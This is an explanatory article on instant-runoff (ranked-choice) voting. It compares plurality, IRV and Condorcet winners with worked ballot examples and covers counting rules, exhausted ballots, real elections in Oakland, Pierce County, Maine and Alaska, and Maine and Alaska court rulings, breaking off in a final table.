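# Majority, plurality and Condorcet winners under ranked-choice counting

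## Ranked ballots and three different winners

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) elects one person from several candidates. Voters rank the candidates in order of preference. If more than half of them rank the same candidate first, that candidate wins. Otherwise, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places, move each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate ranked on it, and count again. They repeat this until someone holds more than half of the ballots that still rank a remaining candidate.

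The method has several names. Americans mostly call it "ranked-choice voting", the term in the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Information*. In Britain it is the "alternative vote", and the notes in the Cabinet Office's *Parliamentary Voting System and Constituencies Act 2011* (2011) use that name in describing the method for a referendum on adopting it for the House of Commons. Australians, who elect their House of Representatives this way, say "preferential voting", though the Parliament of Australia's *Method of voting* gives "alternative vote" as a synonym. Theorists often call it "the Hare rule", after Thomas Hare, an English lawyer who described a system for filling several seats at once in the 1850s. IRV is the one-seat case of that system (Flanigan and Volić, *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, 2026).

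"Ranked-choice voting" is the most misleading of these names, because there are many ways to count ranked ballots and IRV is only one of them. A different method may produce a different winner from the same ballots.

### What a ballot records

A ranked ballot lists candidates from best to worst. "A first, then B, then C" is usually written A > B > C. Three candidates allow six complete rankings, and four allow 24. A voter's first preference is the candidate at the top of their ballot. A preference profile is a table of how many voters chose each ranking, and all the counts below can be done from it alone.

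Many voters don't rank every candidate. A ballot that leaves some candidates out is a partial ranking, and one with a single name on it is a bullet vote. Election laws differ on whether to allow partial rankings. Alaska lets voters rank as many or as few candidates as they like, and the British Act would have done the same. Under what the Electoral Council of Australia and New Zealand describes as full preferential voting, voters must number every candidate, though some of these systems accept one empty box and treat it as the last preference. This loses no information, since only one place is left for that candidate. McCune and Wilson (2026) apply the same reasoning to three-candidate races in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, treating a ballot marked A > B as equivalent to A > B > C, so bullet votes are the only partial ballots that lose information.

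A ballot shows a voter's real opinion only if the voter ranks the candidates honestly. The definitions in this section treat each ranking as honest, which is the standard starting assumption in voting theory.

### Majority and plurality

A majority is more than half of some stated total. A plurality is more votes than any other candidate has. With two candidates, whoever has a plurality also has a majority, unless there is a tie. With more than two, a plurality can fall far short of a majority. A University of Nebraska–Lincoln mathematics textbook uses the example of the 2018 Democratic primary in Massachusetts's 3rd Congressional District. The leading candidate had a plurality with 21.6 percent of the vote to the runner-up's 21.5 percent, though nearly four in five voters had chosen someone else.

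Alaska's elections of November 2026 had one race on each side of the line. Percival (2026), in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, reported the count as it stood on 13 November. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins had 50.81 percent of first choices for governor, a majority, so that race needed no further rounds. In the Senate race Mary Peltola had 49.84 percent to Dan Sullivan's 46.09. Peltola led clearly but held only a plurality, and if the figure stayed below half, the later preferences of the other candidates' voters would come into it. (On the same day's unofficial figures, Alaskans had voted by 53.52 percent to 46.48 to keep the method.)

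Official sources use different terms for majorities and pluralities. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Preferential voting* uses "simple majority" for a plurality, meaning the most votes, and "absolute majority" for more than half. The Parliament of Australia calls a plurality a "relative majority". Alaska's officials write a majority as "50% + 1", which is slightly off for odd totals. Of 101 votes, 51 are a majority, although half plus one would be 51.5. Below, "majority" always means more than half, but the total it refers to needs checking each time.

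### One hundred ballots

Suppose 100 people vote in a race between A, B and C, and all of them rank all three.

| Ballots | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

A has 40 first preferences, B has 35 and C has 25. A would win a plurality election, in which each voter marks one name and the highest total wins. But A has no majority, and the other 60 voters all rank A last.

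No candidate has a majority of first preferences, so IRV eliminates C, who has the fewest. All 25 of C's ballots rank B second, so B rises from 35 votes to 60 and beats A, who stays at 40.

The third way of counting ignores rounds and compares the candidates two at a time. A pairwise contest counts how many ballots rank each of two candidates above the other, whatever their positions on the ballot. Between C and B, the 25 voters who put C first prefer C, and so do the 40 who ranked A first, C second and B third. C therefore beats B by 65 to 35. The following table shows the results for every pair. Each number is the count of ballots that rank the row's candidate above the column's candidate.

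| | above A | above B | above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 40 | 40 |
| **B** | 60 | – | 35 |
| **C** | 60 | 65 | – |

The result of each contest appears in two cells, opposite each other across the diagonal. For B and C they are 35 and 65. If every voter ranks all the candidates, the two cells add up to the number of voters. A candidate wins every contest if each number in their row is larger than the one in the opposite cell. Here C does, beating A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35.

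A candidate who wins every pairwise contest is the Condorcet winner. If N(X, Y) is the number of ballots that rank X above Y, then X is the Condorcet winner when N(X, Y) > N(Y, X) for every other candidate Y. The Condorcet loser is the candidate who loses every pairwise contest, which reverses the inequality. In the example, A is the Condorcet loser because A loses both contests 40 to 60. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, the French theorist who set out the idea in 1785.

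So three defensible counts of one set of ballots elect three different people: A on first preferences, B under IRV, C by pairwise contests.

### Why the pattern looks the way it does

The example is contrived in the sense that most sets of ballots do not produce a different winner under each of the three counts. With three candidates and no ties, there is only one way for all three winners to differ, which the example illustrates.

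The last round of an IRV count between two candidates is a pairwise contest, so a Condorcet winner who reaches it must win. If IRV elects someone else from a field of three, the Condorcet winner must have gone out in the first round, with the fewest first preferences. The first-preference leader then faces the candidate who came second. If the leader does not win under IRV either, the leader has lost to both rivals. So whenever three candidates produce three different winners, the first-preference leader is the Condorcet loser, and the order on first preferences (A, B, C) is the reverse of the order by pairwise contests (C, B, A).

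Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's rival, noticed in the eighteenth century that a Condorcet loser can win a plurality election. McCune and Wilson note that this cannot happen under IRV, apart from some odd cases with ties. A Condorcet loser who reaches the last round loses to the other remaining candidate.

The margins can be narrower than 65 to 35. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with an example of 21 voters and four candidates. A leads with eight first preferences, but 13 voters rank A last. C is the Condorcet winner but beats B by only 11 to 10. Under IRV, D is eliminated first with no first preferences, then C with six, and B beats A by 13 to 8. D does not affect the pattern, since every voter prefers B to D.

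A fourth candidate can break the pattern too. Flanigan and Volić give a profile of 11 voters:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | B > D > A > C |
| 4 | C > A > B > D |
| 1 | A > C > B > D |
| 1 | A > C > D > B |

B wins under plurality with five first preferences. IRV eliminates D, then A, and C beats B 6–5 in the final round. The Condorcet winner is A, who has only two first preferences but beats B 6–5, C 7–4 and D 6–5. The three methods again choose three different winners, but this time the plurality winner does not lose to every other candidate, since B beats D 10–1.

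Partial rankings can change the Condorcet winner. Under the usual convention, a candidate listed on a ballot ranks above every candidate missing from it, and if two candidates are both missing, the ballot counts for neither in their contest. Suppose A's 40 supporters had ranked only A. The IRV count would not change, because A stays in until the final round and officials never look at those voters' second preferences. But the contest between B and C would rest on the other 60 ballots, and B would win it by 35 to 25. B would still beat A by 60 to 40, so B would be the Condorcet winner. C was the Condorcet winner under the full rankings only because of how A's supporters ranked B and C.

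### The Condorcet criterion, and cycles

A voting rule satisfies the Condorcet criterion, or is "Condorcet consistent", if it always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists. Grofman, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, similarly requires the rule to select the Condorcet choice "whenever such a choice exists". Grofman's definition of that choice also specifies that voters are not departing from their true preferences. If they are, the Condorcet winner on the ballots could differ from the one the voters' true preferences would produce.

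C is the Condorcet winner on the 100 ballots, but plurality elects A and IRV elects B. An election that has a Condorcet winner but elects someone else is a Condorcet failure. One such failure is enough to show that a rule does not meet the Condorcet criterion, so neither plurality nor IRV meets it.

The words "whenever such a choice exists" matter, because sometimes there is none. Take three voters:

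| Voter | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. Each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other, so there is no Condorcet winner and no Condorcet loser.

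A cycle can also arise from less symmetric ballots. McCune and Wilson illustrate the IRV count with 19 voters, of whom six rank A > B > C, eight rank B > C > A, four rank C > A > B and one ranks C > B > A. C has the fewest first preferences and is eliminated, and A then beats B by 10 to 9. In the other pairwise contests, B beats C by 14 to 5 and C beats A by 13 to 6. IRV elects A, while a plurality election would elect B with eight votes. The Condorcet criterion has no bearing on either result because no candidate beats both of the others. A method that elects by pairwise contests therefore needs a second rule for breaking cycles, and theorists have proposed many.

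### Which majority?

The three methods choose the same winner when more than half the voters rank one candidate first. That candidate has the most first preferences, wins under IRV before any elimination, and beats every rival pairwise because the same majority prefers that candidate in each contest. Barnett's *The French Connection* describes how Condorcet used an example to criticize the ordinary plurality election, but granted that it could be enough when someone has a majority of the first-place votes.

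When no candidate has a majority of first preferences, the phrase "supported by more than 50 percent of the voters" has more than one meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. In the 100-ballot election, A has the most first preferences but not a majority. B has the support of 60 of the 100 voters once only two candidates remain. A majority prefers C to A, and a larger majority prefers C to B, but only a quarter of voters rank C first.

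## How the elimination rounds produce a winner

In the 100-ballot election, one elimination was enough to turn A's lead into a win for B. A race with ten candidates may need eight eliminations before only two are left, but every round works the same way:

1. Officials count each ballot for the highest-ranked candidate on it who is still in the race.
2. A candidate with more than half of the ballots counted in that round wins.
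3. If there is no such candidate, the one with the fewest ballots goes out.
4. Each of that candidate's ballots moves to the next name on it that is still in the race. If there is no such name, officials set the ballot aside.
5. The count returns to the second step with the new totals.

A ballot counts for one candidate at a time, and it has the same weight whether that candidate is the voter's first choice or fifth. Officials read a lower preference only after every candidate ranked above it has been eliminated. If a voter's second choice is eliminated before the first, the ballot moves to the third choice once the first is eliminated.

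### Winning from third place

Suppose 100 voters give X 35 first preferences, Y 30, W 20 and Z 15. All of Y's and Z's voters rank W second.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Y | 30 | 30 | out |
| W | 20 | 35 | 65 |
| Z | 15 | out | |

X leads in the first round but never gains a vote. Z's ballots bring W level with X in the second round. This tie has no effect because neither candidate has a majority, so all that matters is who is last. Y is last and is eliminated, and Y's ballots move to W, who wins by 65 to 35.

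Leaving ties aside, W won from the lowest possible starting position, second from last in first preferences, because the candidate with the fewest first preferences is eliminated before any ballots are transferred.

W also needed the combined votes of W and Z to exceed Y's, and they had 35 between them against Y's 30. If they had held fewer than 30 together, no transfer from Z could have taken W past Y. Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, uses this arithmetic to test when officials can eliminate several candidates at once. They can do so if the candidates at the bottom have fewer votes combined than the next candidate up. Transfers within the bottom group can't lift any member above the group's combined total, and the group receives no ballots from above because no higher candidate is eliminated before its members are. They would therefore have been eliminated one after another anyway.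 The order doesn't matter either, since each of their ballots ends up with its highest-ranked candidate outside the group.

In the example, the test allows officials to eliminate Z but not Z and W together. Eliminating both would have removed the eventual winner in the first round.

### Comebacks in Oakland and Pierce County

In the 2010 election for mayor of Oakland, California, Don Perata had the most first preferences of the ten candidates. Jean Quan won because transfers from eliminated candidates put her ahead of him.

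Quan was also the Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, analysed the ballots from 182 American elections in which nobody had a majority of first preferences, including Oakland's. IRV elected the Condorcet winner in 179 of them. It elected someone else in two, Burlington's 2009 mayoral election and Alaska's August 2022 special House election. The remaining election, a 2021 Minneapolis council race, had no Condorcet winner.

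In Oakland's mayoral election, the Condorcet winner, Quan, won but came within 2,400 ballots of being eliminated before the final round. Graham-Squire and McCune calculate that Kaplan would have won if 2,400 voters who already ranked Kaplan above Quan had moved Kaplan up to first place. Those changes would not have affected the pairwise contest between the two, which Quan wins, so Kaplan could have won only if Quan had been eliminated earlier.

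The winner of the 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, had also trailed in an earlier round. Graham-Squire and McCune show the ballots as they stood when three candidates remained.

| | Three left | Transfer from Goings | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunney | 118,690 | 13,602 | 132,292 |
| McCarthy | 92,208 | 44,138 | 136,346 |
| Goings | 77,427 | | out |
| No further choice | | 19,687 | |

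McCarthy trailed Bunney by 26,482 votes before the Goings ballots were transferred and led by 4,054 afterward. Of the Goings ballots that went to either finalist, about three in four went to McCarthy. The other 19,687 ranked neither finalist and dropped out of the count. McCarthy, like Quan, was the Condorcet winner.

### Exhausted ballots and Alaska's 2026 House race

A ballot is exhausted when every candidate ranked on it has been eliminated. Ballots that still rank a remaining candidate are called continuing ballots, and only these count toward the majority test in each round. A ballot can be exhausted because the voter chose to rank few candidates, but the rules may also limit the number of rankings. Minneapolis allows only three, however many candidates run. Ranking more candidates would make no difference for a voter whose ballot counts for one of the final two.

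Mistakes in marking a ballot can also remove it from the count. The Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Results* (2026) calls ballots that have left the count "inactive". Under Alaska's rules, a ballot becomes inactive if the count reaches a ranking the voter gave to two candidates or two skipped rankings in a row.

In Alaska's US House race of November 2026, the leader on first preferences won. Nick Begich, the Republican incumbent, had 47.5 percent of first choices to 41.7 percent for Bill Hill, an independent, and won the final round by 51.35 percent to 48.65 percent. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026) gives these state figures for FairVote, a group that campaigns for ranked-choice voting. *Republican Nick Begich wins reelection to Alaska's US House seat* (Bohrer, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the same final shares, rounded. The state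 certified its results on 23 November (*Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results*, Alaska Beacon, 2026).

A few days before the official tabulation, *The Alaska Race That's Closer Than the First-Choice Numbers Suggest* (Hanson, 2026) reported a trial count that shows the rounds in more detail. Newsweek had run the state's file of scanned ballots through counting software. Some ballots were still to come, so the totals differ slightly from the final ones. The table leaves out 2,177 ballots that were blank for this race and 444 that were inactive from the start.

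| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | 133,602 | 133,641 | 135,665 | 137,235 |
| Hill | 116,821 | 116,906 | 118,967 | 129,237 |
| Hafner | 21,798 | 21,821 | 22,737 | out |
| McDermott | 7,427 | 7,460 | out | |
| Write-ins | 429 | out | | |
| Exhausted so far | 0 | 249 | 2,708 | 13,605 |
| Begich's share of continuing ballots | 47.7% | 47.8% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

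Begich's share of the vote rose by nearly four points, while the lead over Hill fell by half, from 16,781 votes to 7,998. Hill gained 12,416 votes from the eliminations and Begich gained only 3,633, which account for about a third of the rise in Begich's share. The rest of the rise came from exhausted ballots dropping out of the total.

The 51.5 percent is a final-round majority, meaning more than half of the continuing ballots when two candidates remain. The same 137,235 votes were 49.0 percent of the ballots counted in the first round and 48.5 percent of all the ballots in the file. Winners commonly finish without a majority of all the votes cast, as happened in 95 of the 182 elections that Graham-Squire and McCune studied.

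Almost half of Hafner's final ballots, 10,897 of them, went to neither finalist. Of the other 11,840, about 87 percent went to Hill. If the exhausted ballots had divided the same way, Begich and Hill would have finished within ten votes of each other. But they might well have divided differently, because someone who ranked Hafner and neither finalist may have had no preference between the two.

Alaska eliminates one candidate per round, normally treating write-ins as a single candidate. Hafner, McDermott and the write-ins had 29,654 first preferences combined, far fewer than Hill had alone, so under Morton's test officials could have eliminated them together and reached the same final totals.

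### Where the count stops

Some rules end the count as soon as a candidate has a majority of the continuing ballots. Others continue the count until two candidates are left. The Alaska Division of Elections describes a mixture of the two, in which state law ends the count immediately if a candidate has a majority of first preferences, but otherwise requires it to continue until two candidates are left, even if one gets a majority earlier.

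Once a candidate holds more than half of the continuing ballots in a round, further eliminations cannot change the winner. Those ballots stay with that candidate, and all the rivals together have fewer. The rivals' ballots can only move to other rivals, become exhausted or pass to the leader, so no rival can catch up.

Stopping the count early does change the published margin. In Alaska's Senate race, Mary Peltola's share of first choices rose from 49.84 percent to just over half by the end of the count, and officials held no further rounds. FairVote ran those rounds using the state's ballot file, and Huang reports that Peltola would have beaten Dan Sullivan by 52.1 percent to 47.9. In the race for governor, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won with 51.0 percent of first choices, but would have had 57.4 percent if the count had continued until two candidates remained. It is therefore a mistake to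 compare a share from a count that stopped early with one from a count that went down to two candidates, even within one state on one day.

The majority test also depends on which total it uses. If a law required more than half of the ballots counted in the first round, even after some ballots had dropped out, neither Begich nor Hill would have reached that number. Such a law would also need a rule that the candidate with more votes wins when two remain.

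### Ties for last place

How officials handle a tie for last place can decide an election. In the 100-ballot example, if five of B's 35 voters move C to first place, above B, then A still has 40 first preferences and B and C have 30 each. If officials eliminate only one of the tied candidates, the other beats A by 60 to 40. If they eliminate both, A wins as the only candidate left, though 60 of the 100 voters rank A last.

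Morton mentions eliminating the tied candidates together as a possible rule, but Australian election laws generally require a countback. Officials go back to the most recent round in which the tied candidates had different totals and eliminate whichever had fewer votes in that round. If there was no such round, as in this example, they draw lots. Alaska also settles ties by lot.

Ties become very unlikely as the number of voters grows, and the results below leave them aside.

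### What the count guarantees

IRV does not always elect the Condorcet winner, but it does guarantee some things about who can win.

Under ranked-choice counting, a candidate with a majority of first preferences wins at once. Morton points out that some other voting rules lack this property. Suppose a rule gives two points for each first place and one for each second. If 51 voters rank A > B > C and 49 rank B > C > A, A gets 102 points and B gets 149, so B wins even though a majority of voters put A first.

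A Condorcet loser never wins, because the final round is a pairwise contest. This holds even if the count stops early, since continuing to two candidates wouldn't change the winner. The argument fails in the tied example only because the double elimination leaves A with no final opponent.

The third guarantee concerns groups of candidates. Suppose more than half of the voters rank every candidate in some set S above every candidate outside it. They needn't agree on the order within S. Then the winner comes from S. Theorists call this the mutual majority property, and Morton states it as a result about "stable coalitions". The proof follows those voters' ballots through the count:

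- While any member of S survives, each of these ballots counts for a member of S, because all the members are above everyone else on it. None of them can exhaust.
- These ballots were more than half of the total at the start. The total can only shrink, so they remain more than half of the continuing ballots.
- No outsider can then have a majority while a member of S survives.
- If only one member of S is left, that candidate holds all of these ballots, which is a majority, and wins.

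A majority of first preferences is the special case in which S has one member. In the 100-ballot election, 60 voters rank both B and C above A, so S can be {B, C}. A therefore cannot win, despite its lead, but this does not determine whether B or C will.

The condition is hard to meet in practice because a ballot meets it only if the voter ranks the whole set. Australian parties try to build such coalitions by "swapping preferences", each asking its supporters to rank the other next. Republicans tried something similar in Alaska's 2026 race for governor, where they had several candidates against one Democrat, Kreiss-Tomkins. Huang reports that two of the Republicans urged voters to rank "1-2-3, not JKT". More than 67 percent of the voters who put a Republican first ranked a second candidate, but up to a third did not. Kreiss-Tomkins had a majority of first choices, so later rankings could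 not have changed the result.

### The one-third threshold

A Condorcet winner with more than a third of the votes, counting first preferences and any transfers received before elimination, is also certain to win, as Morton proves in Proposition 8. Morton measures the third against all valid ballots, but more than a third of the continuing ballots is enough, and the proof is short.

Suppose the Condorcet winner, C, has more than a third of the continuing ballots when three or more candidates remain. The other candidates, of whom there are at least two, share less than two-thirds, so at least one of them has less than a third. C is therefore not last and survives the round. In later rounds C's total can't fall, because ballots leave a candidate only when that candidate is eliminated, and the number of continuing ballots can't rise. C's share therefore stays above a third, and C survives until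 two candidates are left. C then wins, because C beats every rival head to head.

Only the last sentence of the proof relies on C being the Condorcet winner. The rest applies to any candidate, so anyone with more than a third of first preferences reaches the last two if the count goes that far. In Alaska's House race, Begich and Hill each started with more than a third, so they were certain to be the finalists before any ballots were transferred.

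No threshold lower than a third would guarantee that a Condorcet winner avoids elimination. Suppose 300 voters give A 101 first preferences, B 100 and C 99, and all of A's and B's voters rank C second. C beats A by 199 to 101 and B by 200 to 100, but has the fewest first preferences and is eliminated with exactly 33 percent. With more voters, a Condorcet winner can be eliminated with a share as close to a third as one likes.

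But a Condorcet winner can also win with less than a third. In the original 100-ballot election, C is the Condorcet winner and goes out with 25 first preferences to B's 35. Let six of B's voters, one more than in the tied example, put C first:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 |
| C | 31 | 60 |
| B | 29 | out |

C survives with 31 percent of first preferences and wins. C has to avoid last place, and the share of votes needed for that depends on how the other candidates split the rest. A third is the smallest share that is enough however the rest is split.

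When three candidates were left in Pierce County, McCarthy had 32.0 percent of the continuing ballots, just under a third. Goings had 26.9 percent and was eliminated. If Goings had overtaken McCarthy, the count would have eliminated McCarthy, the Condorcet winner. When IRV fails to elect a Condorcet winner, that candidate must have had less than a third of the continuing ballots in every round up to and including the one that eliminated them.

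### Why pairwise results cannot give the IRV winner

The table of pairwise results identifies the Condorcet winner, if there is one, but it is not enough to work out who wins under IRV. Compare the original 100 ballots with a second election:

| Ranking | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| A > C > B | 40 | 30 |
| A > B > C | 0 | 10 |
| B > C > A | 35 | 25 |
| C > B > A | 25 | 35 |

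The pairwise results are the same in both elections. B and C each beat A by 60 to 40, and C beats B by 65 to 35. B wins the first election. In the second, B has 25 first preferences and C has 35, so B is eliminated and C wins.

The elections differ only in that ten of A's voters have moved B above C and ten of B's voters have moved C above B. These changes cancel out in a head-to-head contest between B and C, but not under IRV, because A stays in until the end and officials never read the lower preferences of A's voters. Only the change among B's voters affects the IRV count, moving ten first preferences from B to C.

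In *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems*, Tuynman and Mathieu (2026) design statistical tests for polls that ask people to compare candidates two at a time. They wanted voting rules whose winner depends only on those comparisons. They show that IRV is not such a rule by giving two sets of ballots with identical pairwise results, where A wins the first election but is eliminated in the first round of the second. A poll of head-to-head contests, however large, may therefore leave the IRV winner undetermined.

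With three candidates, the summed first-preference totals show who is eliminated, and the pairwise table then gives the result of the final round. With four, one also needs to know how the ballots would divide among whichever three remain, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly as more candidates are added. Adding up local winners doesn't work. The Alaska Division of Elections publishes a separate IRV result for each precinct, counted as if the precinct were the whole electorate, but these results have no bearing on the statewide outcome. The statewide count needs the rankings themselves because the order of elimination depends on all the ballots together.

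## The case for the first-preference leader

Under a first-preference count, each town counts its ballots once and reports a total for each candidate, and the candidate with the largest sum wins. People who think the first-preference leader should win see this as an advantage, because any voter can check the result by adding up the town figures. Local IRV results can't be added up in this way.

Defenders of the first-preference leader also argue that IRV treats voters unequally. In a plurality election, every voter names one candidate and officials count every ballot once. Under IRV, they say, voters whose favourite is eliminated get to choose again, while the leader's supporters do not.

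Defenders of the first-preference leader also object to counting lower preferences. A voter's fourth choice may be someone they barely tolerate, but in the last round of an IRV count it is worth as much as another voter's first choice. They argue that only a first preference shows real support, and that no candidate should win by relying on lower ones.

### Maine's Second District in 2018

In November 2018 Bruce Poliquin, the Republican incumbent in Maine's Second Congressional District, received the most first preferences but lost to Jared Golden, a Democrat. It was the first US House race decided by ranked-choice voting, according to IVN (2018), a news site that covers election reform. Lance Walker (2018), the federal judge who heard Poliquin's legal challenge, set out the official figures in *Baber et al v. Dunlap*.

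| | First preferences | Transfers | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poliquin | 134,184 | 4,747 | 138,931 |
| Golden | 132,013 | 10,427 | 142,440 |
| Bond | 16,552 | | out |
| Hoar | 6,875 | | out |
| Exhausted | | 8,253 | |

Poliquin led by 2,171 votes, with 46.3 percent of first preferences to Golden's 45.6. Tiffany Bond and William Hoar had no mathematical chance of winning, so the secretary of state, Matthew Dunlap, eliminated them together. Of the 15,174 ballots that moved to a finalist, 69 percent went to Golden, who won by 3,509 votes.

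Poliquin and three other voters, all of whom had ranked only Poliquin, sued to overturn the result. According to IVN, Poliquin's side argued that IRV gives some voters two votes and produces a "faux majority".

In the "two votes" argument, the plaintiffs said their votes had less weight because a Bond supporter could back two candidates. That voter's ballot could count for Bond and then for Golden, while a Poliquin supporter's ballot counted for Poliquin in both rounds. Walker disagreed, because the plaintiffs' ballots stayed in the count and were worth as much in the final round as anyone else's. A federal appeals court had said the same about San Francisco's elections, reasoning that each ballot counts as no more than one vote at each step.

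This is a good answer to the complaint about weight. If Poliquin had been eliminated, his supporters could have used their second choices too. But it does not answer the objection to lower preferences, because a count can treat every ballot alike and still give a fourth choice more importance than it deserves.

The US Constitution says that "the People" of the states choose the members of the House, and the plaintiffs also argued that more than a century of plurality elections had settled what this means. Walker found no support for this in the text, noting that the framers distinguished between majorities and pluralities elsewhere in the Constitution. Early American practice did not support the plaintiffs either. In Connecticut in the 1780s, the legislature chose the governor if no candidate had a majority. It did so five times, and three times it chose someone other than the candidate with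 the most votes.

James Gimpel, a political scientist who testified for the plaintiffs, argued that IRV voters have to predict who the finalists will be, because a ballot that ranks neither has no influence on the last round. In a separate runoff, voters know who the finalists are before they vote. Gimpel pointed to the 3,957 voters who ranked only Bond and the 1,939 who ranked only Hoar, and took their ballots as evidence that they had expected their candidate to win. Walker thought it at least as likely that these voters wanted neither Golden nor Poliquin, which would have produced the same ballots, and noted that Gimpel had not interviewed any Maine voters.

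Even if Gimpel is right, the argument favours a separate runoff over IRV but gives little support to plurality. A Bond supporter in a plurality election also has to guess how others will vote before deciding whether to risk wasting a vote on Bond.

Walker ruled against the plaintiffs on every claim, but the ruling establishes only that Maine may use IRV for congressional elections. Walker wrote that the Constitution does not address whether IRV is a better method, and left that question to voters.

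Poliquin also might not have won a plurality election. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, Bond asked to join the case on the other side because Bond had entered the race expecting IRV to prevent an independent from becoming a "spoiler", someone who takes votes from a similar candidate and so helps a less similar one win. Under plurality rules, Bond might have stayed out, or some of Bond's supporters might have voted for Golden or Poliquin instead. The leader in first preferences under IRV may not be the candidate who would have led if each voter had been allowed only one choice.

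### What "plurality" means in Maine and Alaska

Federal law left Maine free to use IRV for Congress, but the state's constitution says that candidates for governor and the state legislature win by a "plurality" of the votes. In 2017 the seven justices of the Maine Supreme Judicial Court advised the state Senate that IRV conflicts with this requirement.

Maine's original constitution of 1820 required winners to have a majority, with a different fallback for each office if nobody did. Voters for state representative went back to the polls, repeatedly if necessary. Legislators filled empty seats in the state Senate. For governor, the House picked two of the top four candidates and the Senate chose between them. Many elections between 1830 and 1880 ended without a majority, and the fallbacks brought expense, delay and accusations of self-dealing. In 1879 they led to threats of violence. To remedy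 these problems, amendments in 1864, 1875 and 1880 replaced "majority" with "plurality" for the three kinds of office.

The justices reasoned that once officials have counted the votes, the candidate with the most has a plurality and has won. Under the IRV law, which voters had approved in 2016, officials would instead keep counting, and someone else might win. The justices noticed that exhausted ballots could leave an IRV winner with only a plurality too, but they did not think this made the law valid, because it would still pass over the first candidate to get a plurality.

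According to figures the state's attorney general gave the court, nine of the previous eleven winning candidates for governor had a plurality but not a majority. IRV would have required further rounds in all nine elections.

Legislators responded with a law that would have delayed IRV and then repealed it unless the state amended its constitution by December 2021. Voters rejected those parts in June 2018, according to the Maine Legislature's *Ranked Choice Voting in Maine*. Maine kept IRV for primaries and congressional elections and plurality for state general elections.

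In *Kohlhaas v. State* (2022), the Alaska Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion about a similar clause in Alaska's constitution, which gives the governorship to whoever receives "the greatest number of votes". Opponents of IRV said that it broke this rule by demanding a majority and by denying victory to the candidate with the most first preferences.

In response to the demand for a majority, the court said that IRV does not require one, because exhausted ballots let a candidate win with less than half of the votes cast. It cited Golden, whose final total was 49.2 percent of the ballots counted in the first round. Exhausted ballots therefore helped IRV survive this challenge, though they undermine campaigners' promises of majority winners.

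The court said that the first-preference leader is only ahead in an unfinished count, because the count is not over after one round. A ranking is a single vote that gives more information than a single name, and it ends up counting for no more than one candidate. The court also criticized the Maine justices for treating the first round as final without citing any text that required it.

Maine's legislators tried to use this reasoning in LD 1666, a bill that would have extended IRV to state general elections by redefining a vote. Under the bill, a ranked ballot would be an instruction about how to tabulate it, and would become a vote only in the final round, for whichever surviving candidate it ranked highest. The winner would then have a plurality of the "votes" by definition.

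All six justices then on the Maine Supreme Judicial Court rejected this in April 2026. *Opinion of the Justices of the Supreme Judicial Court* (2026) answers the Alaska court's criticism by citing the kind of constitutional text that the Alaska court had asked for. Under Maine's constitution, town officials receive, sort, count and declare the votes, then send lists of the totals to the state. The winner is whoever has a plurality on those lists. A "vote" is therefore a single choice that a town counts once, and the legislature cannot redefine it by statute. Alaska's constitution has no such provisions and leaves the conduct of elections largely to its legislature.

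So the two courts could both be right about their own constitutions. The Maine reading rests on a count that towns can complete themselves, which supporters of the first-preference leader value. But the justices stressed that they were not judging whether IRV was a wise choice.

The League of Women Voters of Maine, which had helped shape the bill, complained that the opinion contained little legal analysis and that the justices seemed to misunderstand how an IRV count works. The Maine Policy Institute considered the opinion firmly grounded in the constitution's text. The opinion is advisory and does not bind the justices in a later case, but it makes clear how they would probably rule.

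Maine therefore uses both methods. IRV applies to primaries and to general elections for president and Congress, and plurality applies to general elections for governor and the state legislature. Changing this would take a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both legislative chambers and then a majority of voters. Lawmakers have not moved forward with one, according to IVN's *Why Can't Maine Use Ranked Choice Voting in Certain Elections?*

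Maine voters used both systems on the same ballot in November 2026. Hannah Pingree, a Democrat, defeated a Republican and an independent for governor under the plurality rule, Kail (2026) reported on election night in *Democrat Hannah Pingree wins race to succeed Janet Mills as Maine governor*. In the Second District, which used IRV, Paul LePage, a Republican, narrowly led Dunlap, who had run the 2018 count as secretary of state (Burns, 2026, *Maine's 2nd District race is heading toward an ranked-choice runoff*). Officials finished the ranked count nine days after the election and confirmed that LePage had won (Hutchinson, 2026, *Ranked choice voting confirms LePage win in Maine 2nd District*).

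Delays in ranked-choice counting are a drawback, even when the first-preference leader wins anyway. Ohm (2026), in *4 takeaways from Maine's ranked-choice runoffs*, describes Republican frustration after the ranked counts for the June primaries continued until two in the morning on a Friday. A slow count is a reason to improve the counting, but it has little bearing on which candidate deserves to win.

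### Winners without a majority

IRV often fails to produce a majority winner, if "majority" means more than half of everyone who voted. This is the opponents' best factual point against IRV's supporters, who often say that it produces majority winners.

Most of the 95 cases that Graham-Squire and McCune found were in elections where voters could not rank everyone. In 72 of the 182 elections, a limit on the number of rankings made a full ranking impossible. (With a limit of three, this happens once there are five candidates, since leaving out only one loses no information.)

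| | Elections | Winner below half | Rate | Winner's average share when below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking impossible | 72 | 57 | 79% | 43.9% |
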